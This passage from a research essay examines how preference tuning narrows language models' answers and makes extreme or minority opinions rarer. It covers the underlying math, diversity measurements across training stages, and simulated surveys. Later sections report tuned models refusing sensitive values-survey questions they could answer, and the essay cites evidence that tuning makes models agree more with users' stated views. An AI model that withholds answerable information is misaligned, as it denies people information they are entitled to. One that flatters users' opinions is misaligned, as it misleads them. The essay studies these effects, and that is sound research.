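*r*₁ − (1/β) ln(π₁/*b*₁) = *r*₂ − (1/β) ln(π₂/*b*₂),

which rearranges to

π₁/π₂ = (*b*₁/*b*₂) × exp(β(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

An answer's tuned probability is proportional to its base probability times exp(β*r*). DPO aims for the same optimum. The formula has no term for controversy, and it isn't specific to language. *GARDO* (2025) applies it to diffusion models, which mostly generate images.

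The rewards come from raters' comparisons. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that if raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2 a share *p* of the time, answer 1's reward minus answer 2's is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

### How a 60% preference becomes near-certainty

Suppose a base model gives a moderate answer 90% of the time and an extreme one 10% of the time, and raters prefer the moderate answer in 60% of comparisons. The reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With β = 10, tuning multiplies the odds in favour of the moderate answer by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Odds of 9 to 1 become 519 to 1, and the extreme share falls from 10% to about 0.19%. An extreme answer that started at 1% would fall to about 0.018%.

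These raters choose the extreme answer four times in ten, but the tuned model gives it about once in 520 replies.

A β of 10 is also mild by normal standards. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put typical values between 10 and 100. They prove that preference optimisation amplifies majority preferences in this way. In their example, 80% of people prefer one answer and 20% prefer another. If the starting model gives both answers equal probability, tuning with β = 10 reduces the less popular answer's probability to 0.0001%.

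Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that tuning narrows a model's answers even when the rewards represent human preferences perfectly. Without the KL penalty, a 51% to 49% split in people's preferences would be enough for the model to give the majority's answer every time. They call the near-total loss of minority preferences "preference collapse".

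Researchers disagree about which part of the objective causes the narrowing. Slocum and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues blame the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead blames maximizing average reward, which the penalty only limits. The formula supports the second view, because removing the penalty makes the narrowing total. But the penalty does prevent the model from matching its raters. In the example, no value of β produces their 60–40 split, because tuning starts from the base model's 90–10 split and narrows it further.

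Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into one part that rewards variety and another that keeps the model close to its starting point, so that developers can set them separately. Their method worked best at a middle setting, because quality fell when they pushed variety too far. Quality may have fallen because some disagreement between raters is just error. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the study's dataset, and a model that exaggerates the majority's preference filters out some of the mistakes along with the minority's real opinions.

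### Adding up the effects of data and tuning

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

ln(tuned odds) = ln(base odds) + β × (reward gap).

The first term on the right comes from what the model learned before preference optimisation, and the second comes from the optimisation itself. The table applies the equation to the odds of an extreme answer against a moderate one. Negative numbers make the extreme answer less likely.

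| Extreme share before tuning | Starting log-odds | Added by tuning | Final log-odds | Extreme share after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.20 | −4.05 | −6.25 | 0.19% |
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.05 | −8.65 | 0.018% |

Scarcity and tuning can therefore both affect the same model, and researchers can compare how much each contributes. Percentages obscure this comparison because tuning removes almost 10 percentage points in the first row and less than 1 in the second, even though it divides the odds by 58 in both. A small drop in percentage points is thus weak evidence that tuning did little, because an opinion that was already rare can fall by only a few points.

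The comparison should also start from the share of people who hold the extreme view. Log-odds of zero mean an even split, which nobody would expect for an unpopular opinion. If 15% of people hold the view, a model that matched them would have log-odds of −1.73. From that starting point, the data accounts for −0.46 and tuning for −4.05 in the first row, so tuning accounts for about 90% of the shortfall. In the second row, the data accounts for −2.86, and tuning's share falls to 59%.

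This calculation separates the effect of training data from that of tuning, but it cannot show whether tuning suppresses extreme opinions specifically or narrows answers of every kind. Both work through the reward gap, which could arise because raters followed a rule against extreme opinions or because they found moderate answers slightly more pleasant to read.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula describes an ideal end point at which training has found the best possible distribution for every prompt. Real training stops earlier, and Xiao and colleagues note that OpenAI appears to stop early partly to limit this kind of bias. At β = 100, the formula would make the extreme answer in the example so rare that nobody would ever see it. This result is better read as showing the direction in which training shifts answers than as a forecast of how often the extreme answer will appear.

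The starting point is usually a model that developers have already put through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so the "base" term can already include narrowing from the example answers. The formula does not cover SFT, which need not reduce variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two answers to the same question match. In three of the four tuned models they tested on social surveys, this happened 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as among real respondents. After enough further fine-tuning on people's actual answers, all four came close to the human rate.

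The effect of SFT on variety therefore depends on how varied the training examples are. Some of the models that Skobelev and colleagues tested on programming problems gave more varied answers than human programmers before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning reduced that variety towards the human level.

The formula also assumes that both models receive the same prompt. But a chatbot's prompt comes inside a template that marks who is speaking, while researchers often give a base model plain text. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that these templates make answers to open-ended prompts more alike, even at high sampling temperatures. If only the tuned model gets the template, the formula will count some of the template's effect as an effect of preference optimisation.

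The example also gives every extreme answer the same reward, but real answers vary in quality. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that a few very high-reward answers can reverse the result. Suppose 1% of the extreme answers are so well argued that raters prefer them to the moderate answer 73% of the time, a reward gap of 1 in their favour. At β = 10, tuning multiplies their odds relative to the moderate answer by about 22,000. The extreme share then rises from 10% to 96%, even though raters still prefer the moderate answer to the other 99% of extreme ones. Strong tuning therefore depends more on the best answers of each kind than on the average ones.

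### Raters' preference for familiar text

Under the formula, tuning doesn't change the relative odds of two answers that earn the same reward, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026). So if tuning removes variety from jokes and cat names as well as from political answers, raters must have at least slight preferences among jokes and cat names too.

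Even very slight preferences among raters can be enough to narrow a model's answers. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms between which people have no strong preference, and argue that tuning would still make the model use one of them nearly all the time. Whether this happens depends on the strength of the preference and on β. If raters prefer one synonym 52% of the time and the model starts out equally likely to use either, the favoured word reaches 69% at β = 10 and 99.97% at β = 100. If raters have no preference at all, neither word becomes more likely.

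Zhang and colleagues suggest a preference that could operate on every subject. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, and raters may do the same. Zhang and colleagues call this "typicality bias". They model an answer's reward as its true quality plus α times the logarithm of its base probability, where α is the strength of the bias. In the convention used here, the optimum among equally good answers is then

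tuned probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + αβ).

Any positive α makes the exponent greater than 1, which favours answers that were already common. Suppose a base model suggests four equally good cat names with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. With α = 0.4 and β = 10, the exponent is 5, and the probabilities become 79%, 19%, 2.5% and 0.08%. The rarest name almost never appears, even though no rater thinks it is bad.

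To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and the same correctness score, and measured the probability that two large base models assigned to each answer. Raters tended to judge the more probable answer more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other. When one answer was more typical by one standard deviation, the odds that raters would favour it were 42% to 47% higher.

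In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This is weaker evidence, because the comparison did not control for correctness, and in one dataset the preferences came from GPT-4. Even when two answers are equally correct, the more probable one may be clearer or better organised, in which case raters are rewarding good writing as well as familiarity.

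The estimates of α must be converted before they are used in the formula, because they are based on the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, an α of 0.57 for the per-token average becomes 0.0057 for the whole answer. The exponent would then be only 1.06 at β = 10 and 1.57 at β = 100. For a one-token answer, such as the letter of a survey option, it would be 6.7 at β = 10. Typicality bias is a convincing reason to expect some narrowing on every subject, but the measurements do not show that it is strong enough to explain most of the narrowing in long replies.

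### Distributions that models can describe but not sample

A tuned model may still contain information about the answers it no longer gives. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o a target distribution and asked it for one answer in each of 200 separate calls. When the target was 70% A and 30% B, the model answered A all 200 times. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time, so the instruction changed only which single answer the model gave.

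The model did little better without a set target. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to choose 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls. Five other tuned models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each also chose one number disproportionately often.

Jang and colleagues then compared ten prompts across five target distributions. They measured error by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to match the target. With eight of the prompts, they asked for one answer per call, sometimes adding step-by-step instructions for making a random choice, and the average errors ranged from 0.43 to 0.52. With the other two, they asked for the whole distribution in a single reply, either as a list of answers or as probabilities, and the average error was 0.03.

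This contrast alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because the prompt had stated the target and a model could describe it by repeating the numbers. A better test would be to have the model describe a distribution that is not in the prompt.

Jang and colleagues used 100 questions from Pew surveys, each with five ordered answers. They first simulated the survey in the usual way, giving GPT-4o the profiles of 100 imaginary Americans, with details such as age, education and party, and collecting one answer for each. The average distance from the real results was 0.46. They then asked the model, once per question and without profiles, to estimate how the public had answered. This cut the distance to 0.22. Three smaller open models also did better when they estimated the distribution of answers than when they simulated individuals.

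Even on the 25 questions the model described worst, its descriptions did better than the simulated respondents, with an average distance of 0.34 compared with 0.49. So sampling did not fail just because the model lacked information about public opinion.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast on a harmless subject. When asked directly to name an American state, models repeatedly gave the same few, such as California and Texas. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed states with probabilities, the probabilities closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of web text. This is the basis of their method, verbalized sampling, which prompts a model for several answers with their probabilities. It made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did.

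The stated probabilities may not be what produces the extra variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all possible answers, and verbalized sampling performed about equally well or worse. With GPT-4o on simple questions, the plain request eventually covered 94.1% of the valid answers in one version of the test, compared with 92.2% for verbalized sampling. Much of the gain may come from asking for several answers in one reply, where repeating the first would be an obvious mistake. But this test counted which answers appeared, so it does not show whether the stated probabilities were accurate.

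The model can describe rare answers that it seldom gives when sampled, which shows that it still contains information about them. This does not show that it would argue for those answers if it had been tuned differently, because a model can estimate how popular an opinion is without being likely to express it.

### What this means for simulated surveys

Repeated calls to a tuned model mostly produce the same answer, so they don't add separate opinions as additional respondents in a real poll do. Jang and colleagues tested 20 of the Pew questions with five profiles each, running each of the 100 combinations 50 times. The model gave the same answer every time in 57 combinations, and in 80 it gave one answer more than 90% of the time.

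A profile with six personal details fits many thousands of people, who disagree with one another, though any one of them might answer as consistently as the model does. Suppose that 70% of one group and 40% of another, equally large group support a policy. If the model always gives each group's majority answer, the simulated groups show 100% and 0% support. The overall figure of 50% is close to the true 55%, so the survey looks reasonable, but the gap between the groups has grown from 30 points to 100. The simulated survey would also completely miss an extreme position held by 15% of every group.

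Calling the model more times cannot fix this and may make the wrong result look precise. More realistic profiles did not help either. When Jang and colleagues drew their profiles from people who had answered each question, the average distance from the real results was 0.48, about the same as before.

Raising the sampling temperature has little effect when the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. When the target was 70% A and 30% B, the model gave A more than a million times the probability of B. Reaching the 70–30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's maximum is 2.

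Varying the prompt helped more. When Jang and colleagues shuffled the order of the options, reworded the question and moved the profile within the prompt, the average distance fell from 0.46 to 0.36. The differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans also moved closer to those between real Democrats and Republicans. So part of what looks like a firm opinion is a response to one particular wording.

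Researchers who need only the overall distribution can ask a model for it directly. But the model's training data may include the results of well-known surveys, so its accuracy on Pew questions may not carry over to a new question or a less studied population. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check in advance whether the model's answer is accurate if no real survey exists.

### What narrowing predicts

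If narrowing is the main cause, tuning should remove the less favoured answers, whether or not they are extreme. Suppose a base model gave answers in the same proportions as Gallup's abortion poll, and tuning then raised each probability to the fifth power, as in the cat-name example.

| When abortion should be legal | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Under any circumstances | 33% | 52% |
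| In only a few | 32% | 45% |
| Never | 17% | 2% |
| Under most circumstances | 15% | 1% |

After tuning, one of the two extreme answers becomes more common and the other almost disappears. The same happens to the two moderate answers. A rule against extreme opinions would have made both extreme answers less common.

Raters' preferences can also outweigh how common an answer was before tuning. In the earlier example, if raters had preferred the extreme answer 60% of the time, its share would have risen from 10% to 86%. Dierking and colleagues found that training could move a model's default answers to either end of a scale of cultural values, even when the model initially leaned the other way. Shapira and colleagues show that if raters reward agreement with the user, tuning will make the model agree more often. A narrowed model might therefore endorse an extreme opinion more readily when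 the user has already expressed it.

Narrowing could also explain why some models' political answers are so much more one-sided than web text. Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones 64 to 36 in Dolma 3, and raising those odds to the eighth power gives about 100 to 1. This could happen even if no rater wanted a liberal model, although nobody outside the companies knows the actual exponent for a commercial chatbot.

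The explanation also predicts an equal loss of variety on harmless questions, provided that raters' preferences there are equally strong. "Equal" here means the same change in log-odds. If tuning reduces an uncommon cat name from 20% of answers to 3%, the same change in log-odds would reduce a political opinion from 5% to about 0.6%. Tuning has affected both equally, even though the name loses 17 percentage points and the opinion loses fewer than 5. If the opinion fell much further than that, raters or safety rules must have disfavored it specifically.

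## Opinions and variety before and after tuning

If extreme opinions are scarce in the training data, a base model should already give few of them, whereas if tuning suppresses them or narrows the range of the model's answers, they should disappear during tuning. Studies that tested the same model at successive stages of training found that its answers became much less varied during tuning, on harmless subjects as well as contested ones. But none of the studies counted extreme opinions directly, and some of the variety in base models' survey answers is noise.

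### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, from summarising news to discussing values. They collected 16 replies to each prompt, using 500 prompts for most tasks. They used software to turn each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how far apart the replies to the same prompt were. A score of 0 means all 16 replies had the same meaning.

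Apart from the base model, the versions belong to three lines. The Think models reason step by step before they answer, and the Instruct models answer directly. The RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT or preference optimisation. The table shows the change in variety at each stage as a share of the base model's variety, averaged over the 15 tasks.

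| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

The Think line lost most of its variety in SFT, before the preference optimisation described in the previous section. The 2.3 million example answers used in SFT came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and Karouzos and colleagues think variety fell because those answers were so similar. The Instruct line started from the Think model after SFT and trained on examples from more sources, including several GPT models. This raised its variety from 38% of the base model's to 62%, but DPO then lowered it again. The recovery fits the idea that broader examples preserve variety, though retraining an already narrowed model may have its own effect.

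Reinforcement learning by itself removed little variety, but the RL-Zero models also changed little in other ways. They solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. When a language model compared their stories with the base model's, it chose each about half the time. Their training rewarded things like mathematics, code and following instructions, so these results don't show what reinforcement learning on human preferences would do.

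### Values, news summaries and arithmetic

The figures for separate tasks show whether contested subjects lost more than harmless ones.

| Task | Base model | Final Think model | Final Instruct model | Loss in Think | Loss in Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values and contested topics (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.091 | 0.090 | 78% | 78% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.353 | 0.075 | 0.115 | 79% | 67% |
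| News summaries (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.081 | 80% | 82% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.078 | 70% | 55% |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.202 | 63% | 63% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 0.198 | 0.122 | 0.101 | 38% | 49% |

Karouzos and colleagues describe the value questions as among the Think line's steepest losses. Yet one set of news summaries lost slightly more, and the school mathematics problems lost 70%, although developers have no reason to censor either. WildBench, the researchers' other test for a range of perspectives, lost 48%, less than the mathematics problems.

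Some of the loss of variety in mathematics is an improvement, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different answers. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 57% to 64% of the loss remained. Value questions have no answer key, so nobody can make the same correction for them. Some of the base model's variety on PRISM was probably poor writing, since a language model used as a judge rated the tuned models' replies better in more than 80% of comparisons.

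Switching off the Think model's step-by-step reasoning raised its variety on PRISM only slightly, from 0.091 to 0.102. Some news summaries became more varied without the reasoning, but they also became much worse. The narrowing on value questions therefore seems to come from what the model learned rather than from its step-by-step reasoning.

A model can get a low score without always taking the same side. A chatbot that answered every question about immigration with the same survey of opinions, from closing the border to opening it completely, would score close to zero even though each reply mentioned both extremes. Karouzos and colleagues also checked whether replies to the same prompt contradicted one another. On PRISM, the Think model's replies still contradicted one another on balance, while the Instruct model's did not. The researchers could not tell whether the contradictions came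 from different opinions or from incoherence, and they acknowledge that their measures cannot show which perspectives disappeared.

### Ten answers to the same question

A comparison of the base and tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B seems to show an even sharper contrast. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) asked each version 200 factual questions, ten times each, and grouped answers whose letter pairs overlapped by at least 40%. The base model's ten answers fell into 9.26 groups on average, and the tuned model's into 3.58. All ten answers fell into one group for 1% of questions before tuning and 28.5% after. For example, when Liu asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the tuned model replied every time that they pass harmlessly through the body.

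Much of this contrast depends on the length of the answers. Liu cut them off at 40 tokens, which leaves little room for different wording. Raising the limit to 200 tokens on 50 of the questions increased the tuned model's average from 3.02 groups to 8.30. Even then, all ten of its answers fell into one group on 8% of the questions, compared with almost none for the base model.

The size of the effect also depends on how developers tune a model. Tuning Mistral 7B into Zephyr reduced the number of groups from 9.28 to 8.01, while tuning Llama 3.1 8B into Tulu 3 reduced it only from 9.46 to 9.31. Tuning therefore does not always narrow answers severely, at least on factual questions. These results are weak evidence about opinions, because giving the same answer ten times is usually good when the answer is true.

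### Distance from public opinion

Studies of survey answers address the question more directly, because they compare a model's answers with those of real people. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues tested several base models and their tuned versions on questions from international opinion surveys. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the models' answers and people's, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. After tuning, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma 7B. The tuned models' answers also varied less.

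The one exception was GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire, where the distance fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about that result because they could not confirm that one of the OpenAI models they compared was the base version of the other.

The base models matched people poorly, even when they were closer to people than the tuned models were. By the same measure, the answers of Americans and Japanese were only 0.26 apart, closer than the answers of any of the base models were to those of either group.

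In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) had models predict how 22 groups of Americans, such as Southerners, had answered about 500 Pew questions. They measured how far, on average, the predicted probability would have to move along the answer scale to match each group's answers. They provide two benchmarks for this distance, a model that gives every option the same probability and a second sample of real respondents.

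| Source of the predicted answers | Average distance from people's answers |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.178 |
| Llama 2 7B, with a prompt only | 0.173 |
| Llama 3 70B, with a prompt only | 0.138 |
| Llama 2 7B, after training on surveys | 0.106 |
| Llama 3 70B, after training on surveys | 0.094 |
| A second sample of respondents | 0.031 |

With the best of three prompt formats, Llama 2 7B's answers were barely closer to people's than an even split was. Llama 3 70B closed 27% of the gap between the even split and the second sample of respondents. Fine-tuning on 3,229 other survey questions raised this to 57% and also improved predictions for a different organisation's survey. This training taught the model to predict each group's whole distribution of answers, not just the most common one. Further training can therefore make a model's answers match people's better,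 provided the training examples preserve people's disagreements.

### Predicting choices in games

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, report that Suh and colleagues also found tuned models much worse than base models at predicting opinions from a prompt alone. Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the same difference appears when models predict what people do. They compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models on 10,050 decisions that people had made in games with several rounds, including the prisoner's dilemma and bargaining over money. Each model read the game so far and gave the probability that the player would make a particular choice, such as accepting an offer.

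For each type of game, the researchers correlated each model's probabilities with people's decisions. They left out pairs of base and tuned models in which either model rarely produced a usable decision or both predicted poorly. In the remaining comparisons, the base model did better 213 times and the tuned model 22 times. Base models still did better about five times as often when both versions received the same prompt, with or without a chat template, so prompt format doesn't explain the difference.

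The result reversed in simpler situations. Tuned models did better in 57 of 71 comparisons on single-round games and in 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. Even in the bargaining games, they led 61 to 32 in the first round, but they trailed 4 to 82 from the second round on. This counts against the idea that tuning simply damages a model's ability to predict people.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning moves a model away from what people do and towards what people approve of. The two are often similar in a single-round game, but over several rounds people bluff, retaliate and hold grudges. If tuning has the same effect on opinions, a model will favour positions raters consider reasonable, and many extreme opinions will become rarer without a rule against them. However, the study did not test opinions, and some extreme positions are popular enough that raters may well approve of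 them.

### Whether a base model's variety is noise

A base model that picked its survey answers at random would appear to hold a wide range of opinions. If tuning then taught it to respond to the question, tuning would seem to have removed opinions the model never had. This is a serious objection to the survey comparisons, and *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) provides strong evidence for it.

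Researchers gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey and recorded the probability of each answer letter. The answers depended heavily on the letter labels and their order, and many smaller models chose A almost regardless of which answer it stood for.

Suppose a model always gives answer A a probability of 80%. It seems 80% in favour when A means "yes" and 80% against when A means "no". Averaging the two versions gives an even split, which looks like the answers of a divided public. A model that gave "yes" 80% in both versions would still be at 80% after averaging.

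When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over different orders in this way, base models of every size split their answers almost evenly on every question, even on whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no. Tuned models' answers were less even, but usually no closer to the census. GPT-4 matched the census best, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

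The researchers found a similar pattern in the opinion surveys from earlier studies. A model appeared to agree most with whichever group had the most evenly divided answers. Santurkar and colleagues had found that base models resembled moderates more than liberals or conservatives, but moderates were also the ideological group whose answers were closest to an even split. The resemblance may therefore have nothing to do with the models' politics. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) shows that the problem persists when a tuned Olmo 3.1 model estimates the distribution of opinions. Among 66 countries and regions, Mongolia's answers matched the model's estimates second best because they were spread almost evenly.

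A model that splits its probability evenly among the answers can match public opinion more closely than one that knows which answer is most common. In the invented immigration survey from the first section, 15%, 20%, 30%, 20% and 15% of people chose the five options. An even split would have to move only 10% of its probability to match them, while a model that always gave the most common answer would have to move 70%. The distances that Sorensen and colleagues measured could therefore have grown after tuning even if the base models knew nothing about public opinion.

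The same problem affects a larger comparison. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets of human answers and found that tuning improved predictions on questions where people mostly agreed but worsened them where people were divided. Replacing random guesses with confident answers would have the same effect, because an even split is nearly right when people are divided and badly wrong when they agree. But not all the base models were guessing, since the best one scored 15.9 on a scale where an even split scores 0 and a perfect match scores 100.

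For some tasks, such as picking a random number, an even spread is the best possible response. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick numbers, the base version of OLMo 2 7B gave the most likely of 30 numbers a probability of only 4.5%, compared with 3.3% for a perfectly random choice. Tuning made models much more likely to pick particular numbers, which is a real loss of variety in this task. On an opinion question, an even spread is harder to interpret, because it might mean that the model has learned about a real disagreement or that it has not understood the question.

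### Tests that avoid this problem

The objection largely does not apply to the study of games. A model that gave random probabilities, or the same probability for every decision, would show no correlation with what people did, so the base models' advantage must come from information about human behaviour.

Both Liu and Karouzos et al. avoid the problem of labels and order by collecting written replies, but a base model's writing can also vary because the model drifts off the subject. Correct answers to mathematics and programming problems are better evidence, since random text would rarely solve them. The base model's correct answers to a problem fell into about 1.7 distinct kinds on average, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 for the tuned models on most of these tasks. The tuned models' correct answers are therefore less varied too, but the difference is much smaller than the overall loss of variety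 suggests.

Ceron and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model's positions closely followed those in its training text, which is the best evidence that base models' opinions are not just noise. But this result concerns average positions, so it does not show that the model also learned how many people hold each extreme.

### Why the stage does not identify the cause

Comparisons of models before and after tuning are evidence against scarce training data as the only explanation. The base model and the assistant share the same pretraining, so a shortage of extreme text in that data cannot explain why the range of replies narrows after tuning. Tuning must contribute something, but survey answers are too noisy to show clearly how many extreme opinions the base model gave in the first place.

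It is much harder to tell whether that contribution is suppression or general narrowing, because both SFT and DPO include safety examples. The RL-Zero models don't resolve this either, because they skipped both the safety examples and all the other example answers and preference pairs. Leaving out either group could have preserved their variety.

News summaries, a harmless subject, lost as much variety as contested questions about values, so general narrowing could explain the whole loss on PRISM. Safety tuning may still have had an effect, but it would be hard to detect once general narrowing had removed nearly all the variety. DPO removed 23% of the base model's variety in the Instruct line but only 4% in the Think line, where SFT had left much less to remove.

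Either cause could make the 16 replies more alike and so produce the same score. Suppression might replace a range of opinions with one standard refusal or balanced survey, while narrowing might leave the model repeating its most common opinion. Besides tuning a model with and without the safety examples, researchers could separate the two causes by recording which positions disappear, or by testing whether the tuned model still contains the opinions it no longer states.

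## Whether unstated extreme views remain inside the model

The suppression explanation is right only if a tuned model has a tendency to state extreme opinions and safety tuning suppresses that tendency. Knowing about those opinions is not enough. There is good evidence that tuned models keep their knowledge of extreme and partisan views. The evidence that they keep a tendency to endorse those views is much weaker, mainly because an experiment that brings out extreme answers may also create the tendency.

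### Reading the answer behind a refusal

In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which answer a model was leaning towards when it refused. They put 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index to 26 models, and compared the results with 1.53 million answers from people in 16 Middle Eastern and North African countries. Some prompts named no nationality, while others told the model to imagine being, for example, Egyptian, or asked how an average Egyptian would respond.

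The researchers classed 29 of the questions as sensitive, meaning that safety tuning often targets their subjects, such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. They classed 47 as benign, such as how important family is, and the remaining 788 as in between. The finished assistants refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones.

Even when a reply begins "I cannot answer", the model has first given a probability to every possible opening token, including the numbers on the answer scale. Zahraei and colleagues took the probabilities of those numbers and rescaled them to total 100%. Suppose the numbers 1 to 4 had probabilities of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.2%, and almost everything else went to the word "I". After rescaling they become 10%, 20%, 50% and 20%, which gives an average answer of 2.8. The researchers then compared that average with the survey's:

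score = 1 − |model's average − survey average| / (highest answer − lowest answer).

If the survey average were 3.0, the withheld answer would score 1 − 0.2/3, or about 0.93.

On the sensitive questions, withheld answers scored 0.718 on average and stated answers scored 0.690. Withheld answers were more accurate than stated ones in 19 of the 23 tuned models. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that tuning mostly blocks accurate answers and leaves the underlying knowledge in place.

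The difference is small, less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. Neither score is high, since a model that always chose the exact middle of the scale would get at least 0.5 on every question. An average over several options also tends to be closer to the middle than a single stated answer, which could make withheld answers look more accurate than they are.

A stricter comparison averaged withheld and stated answers to the same question in the same way. The gap on sensitive questions was 0.025, with a 2.5% probability of arising by chance. Benign questions showed no significant gap, and withheld answers were slightly worse on moderately sensitive questions. A general flaw in the method should have affected every kind of question, so this pattern supports the researchers' interpretation.

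### Refusals at each stage of tuning

Zahraei and colleagues used the Olmo 3 models to see when refusals increased. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter model on the sensitive questions, when it was told to imagine being from a particular country.

| Stage | Refusal rate | Accuracy of stated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.205 | 0.477 |
| After SFT | 0.093 | 0.599 |
| After DPO | 0.186 | 0.670 |
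| After reinforcement learning | 0.357 | 0.667 |

Between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and the end of training, refusals nearly quadrupled, but the answers the model did give were no less accurate. If tuning were erasing what the model knew about these countries, those answers should have become less accurate.

That argument is incomplete, because accuracy covers only the questions a model still answers. A model that started refusing the questions it knew least about could lose knowledge without its score falling. To check for this in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo, the researchers compared accuracy on only the questions that all four versions had answered. Accuracy still rose, from 0.513 in the base model to 0.581 after DPO.

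The base model's results fit suppression less well. Its refusal rate of 0.205 includes every reply without a usable answer, so it probably reflects trouble following the instructions more than caution. Its accuracy of 0.477 is worse than always choosing the middle. The base model may have learned more than it could express in this format, but on this measure accurate answers appeared only during SFT. The study is therefore better evidence that tuning after SFT blocked answers the SFT model would have given than that these views survived from pretraining.

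### Suppressed and misrepresented views

A model can fail to convey a view for two reasons. Zahraei and colleagues call a view suppressed if the model represents it accurately but does not state it, and misrepresented if the model answers readily but gets it wrong. They sorted the 29 sensitive questions by how often models refused them and how accurate the stated answers were.

| Group | Questions | Refusals | Stated answers | Likely remedy |
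|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | 11 | Frequent | Accurate | Different prompts or preference data |
| Misrepresented | 9 | Rare | Inaccurate | Training data from the region |
| Well aligned | 9 | Rare | Accurate | None needed |

Suppose many people in a country believe university matters more for boys than for girls, and a chatbot never reports this. If it refuses the question, tuning may be suppressing the view, and changing the tuning could bring it out. If it confidently says that people there favour equal education, it is misrepresenting the view, and there is no refusal to remove. Someone who notices only that the view is missing could easily choose the wrong remedy.

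The boundaries between the groups are partly a matter of judgement. The researchers used a clustering method to separate the questions with many refusals from the rest, but they chose the cutoff between misrepresented and well-aligned questions themselves.

The averages by topic also fit the explanation poorly. Zahraei and colleagues describe questions about LGBTQ+ people as typical of suppression and questions about gender equality as typical of misrepresentation, but the stated answers scored 0.58 on both topics. Only the refusal rates differed, at 42% for questions about LGBTQ+ people and 22% for those about gender equality. A high refusal rate does not show that the model had an accurate answer to withhold.

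Written answers provide more direct evidence than probabilities. When the prompt asked about an average citizen instead of telling the model to be one, refusals of sensitive questions fell from 24.1% to 17.6%. In one case, the finished Olmo 32B refused to say, as an Egyptian, whether terrorism could be justified. When asked how an average Egyptian would respond, it answered 1 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The survey average was 1.1.

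In that refusal, the model withheld a condemnation of terrorism, so it seems to have reacted to the subject rather than the position. Tuning that works this way will suppress both popular and unpopular opinions on a subject. The researchers list 15 cases in which a model refused one version of a question but gave an answer close to the survey average to the other. But these examples were selected, so they can't show how often answers obtained this way are right.

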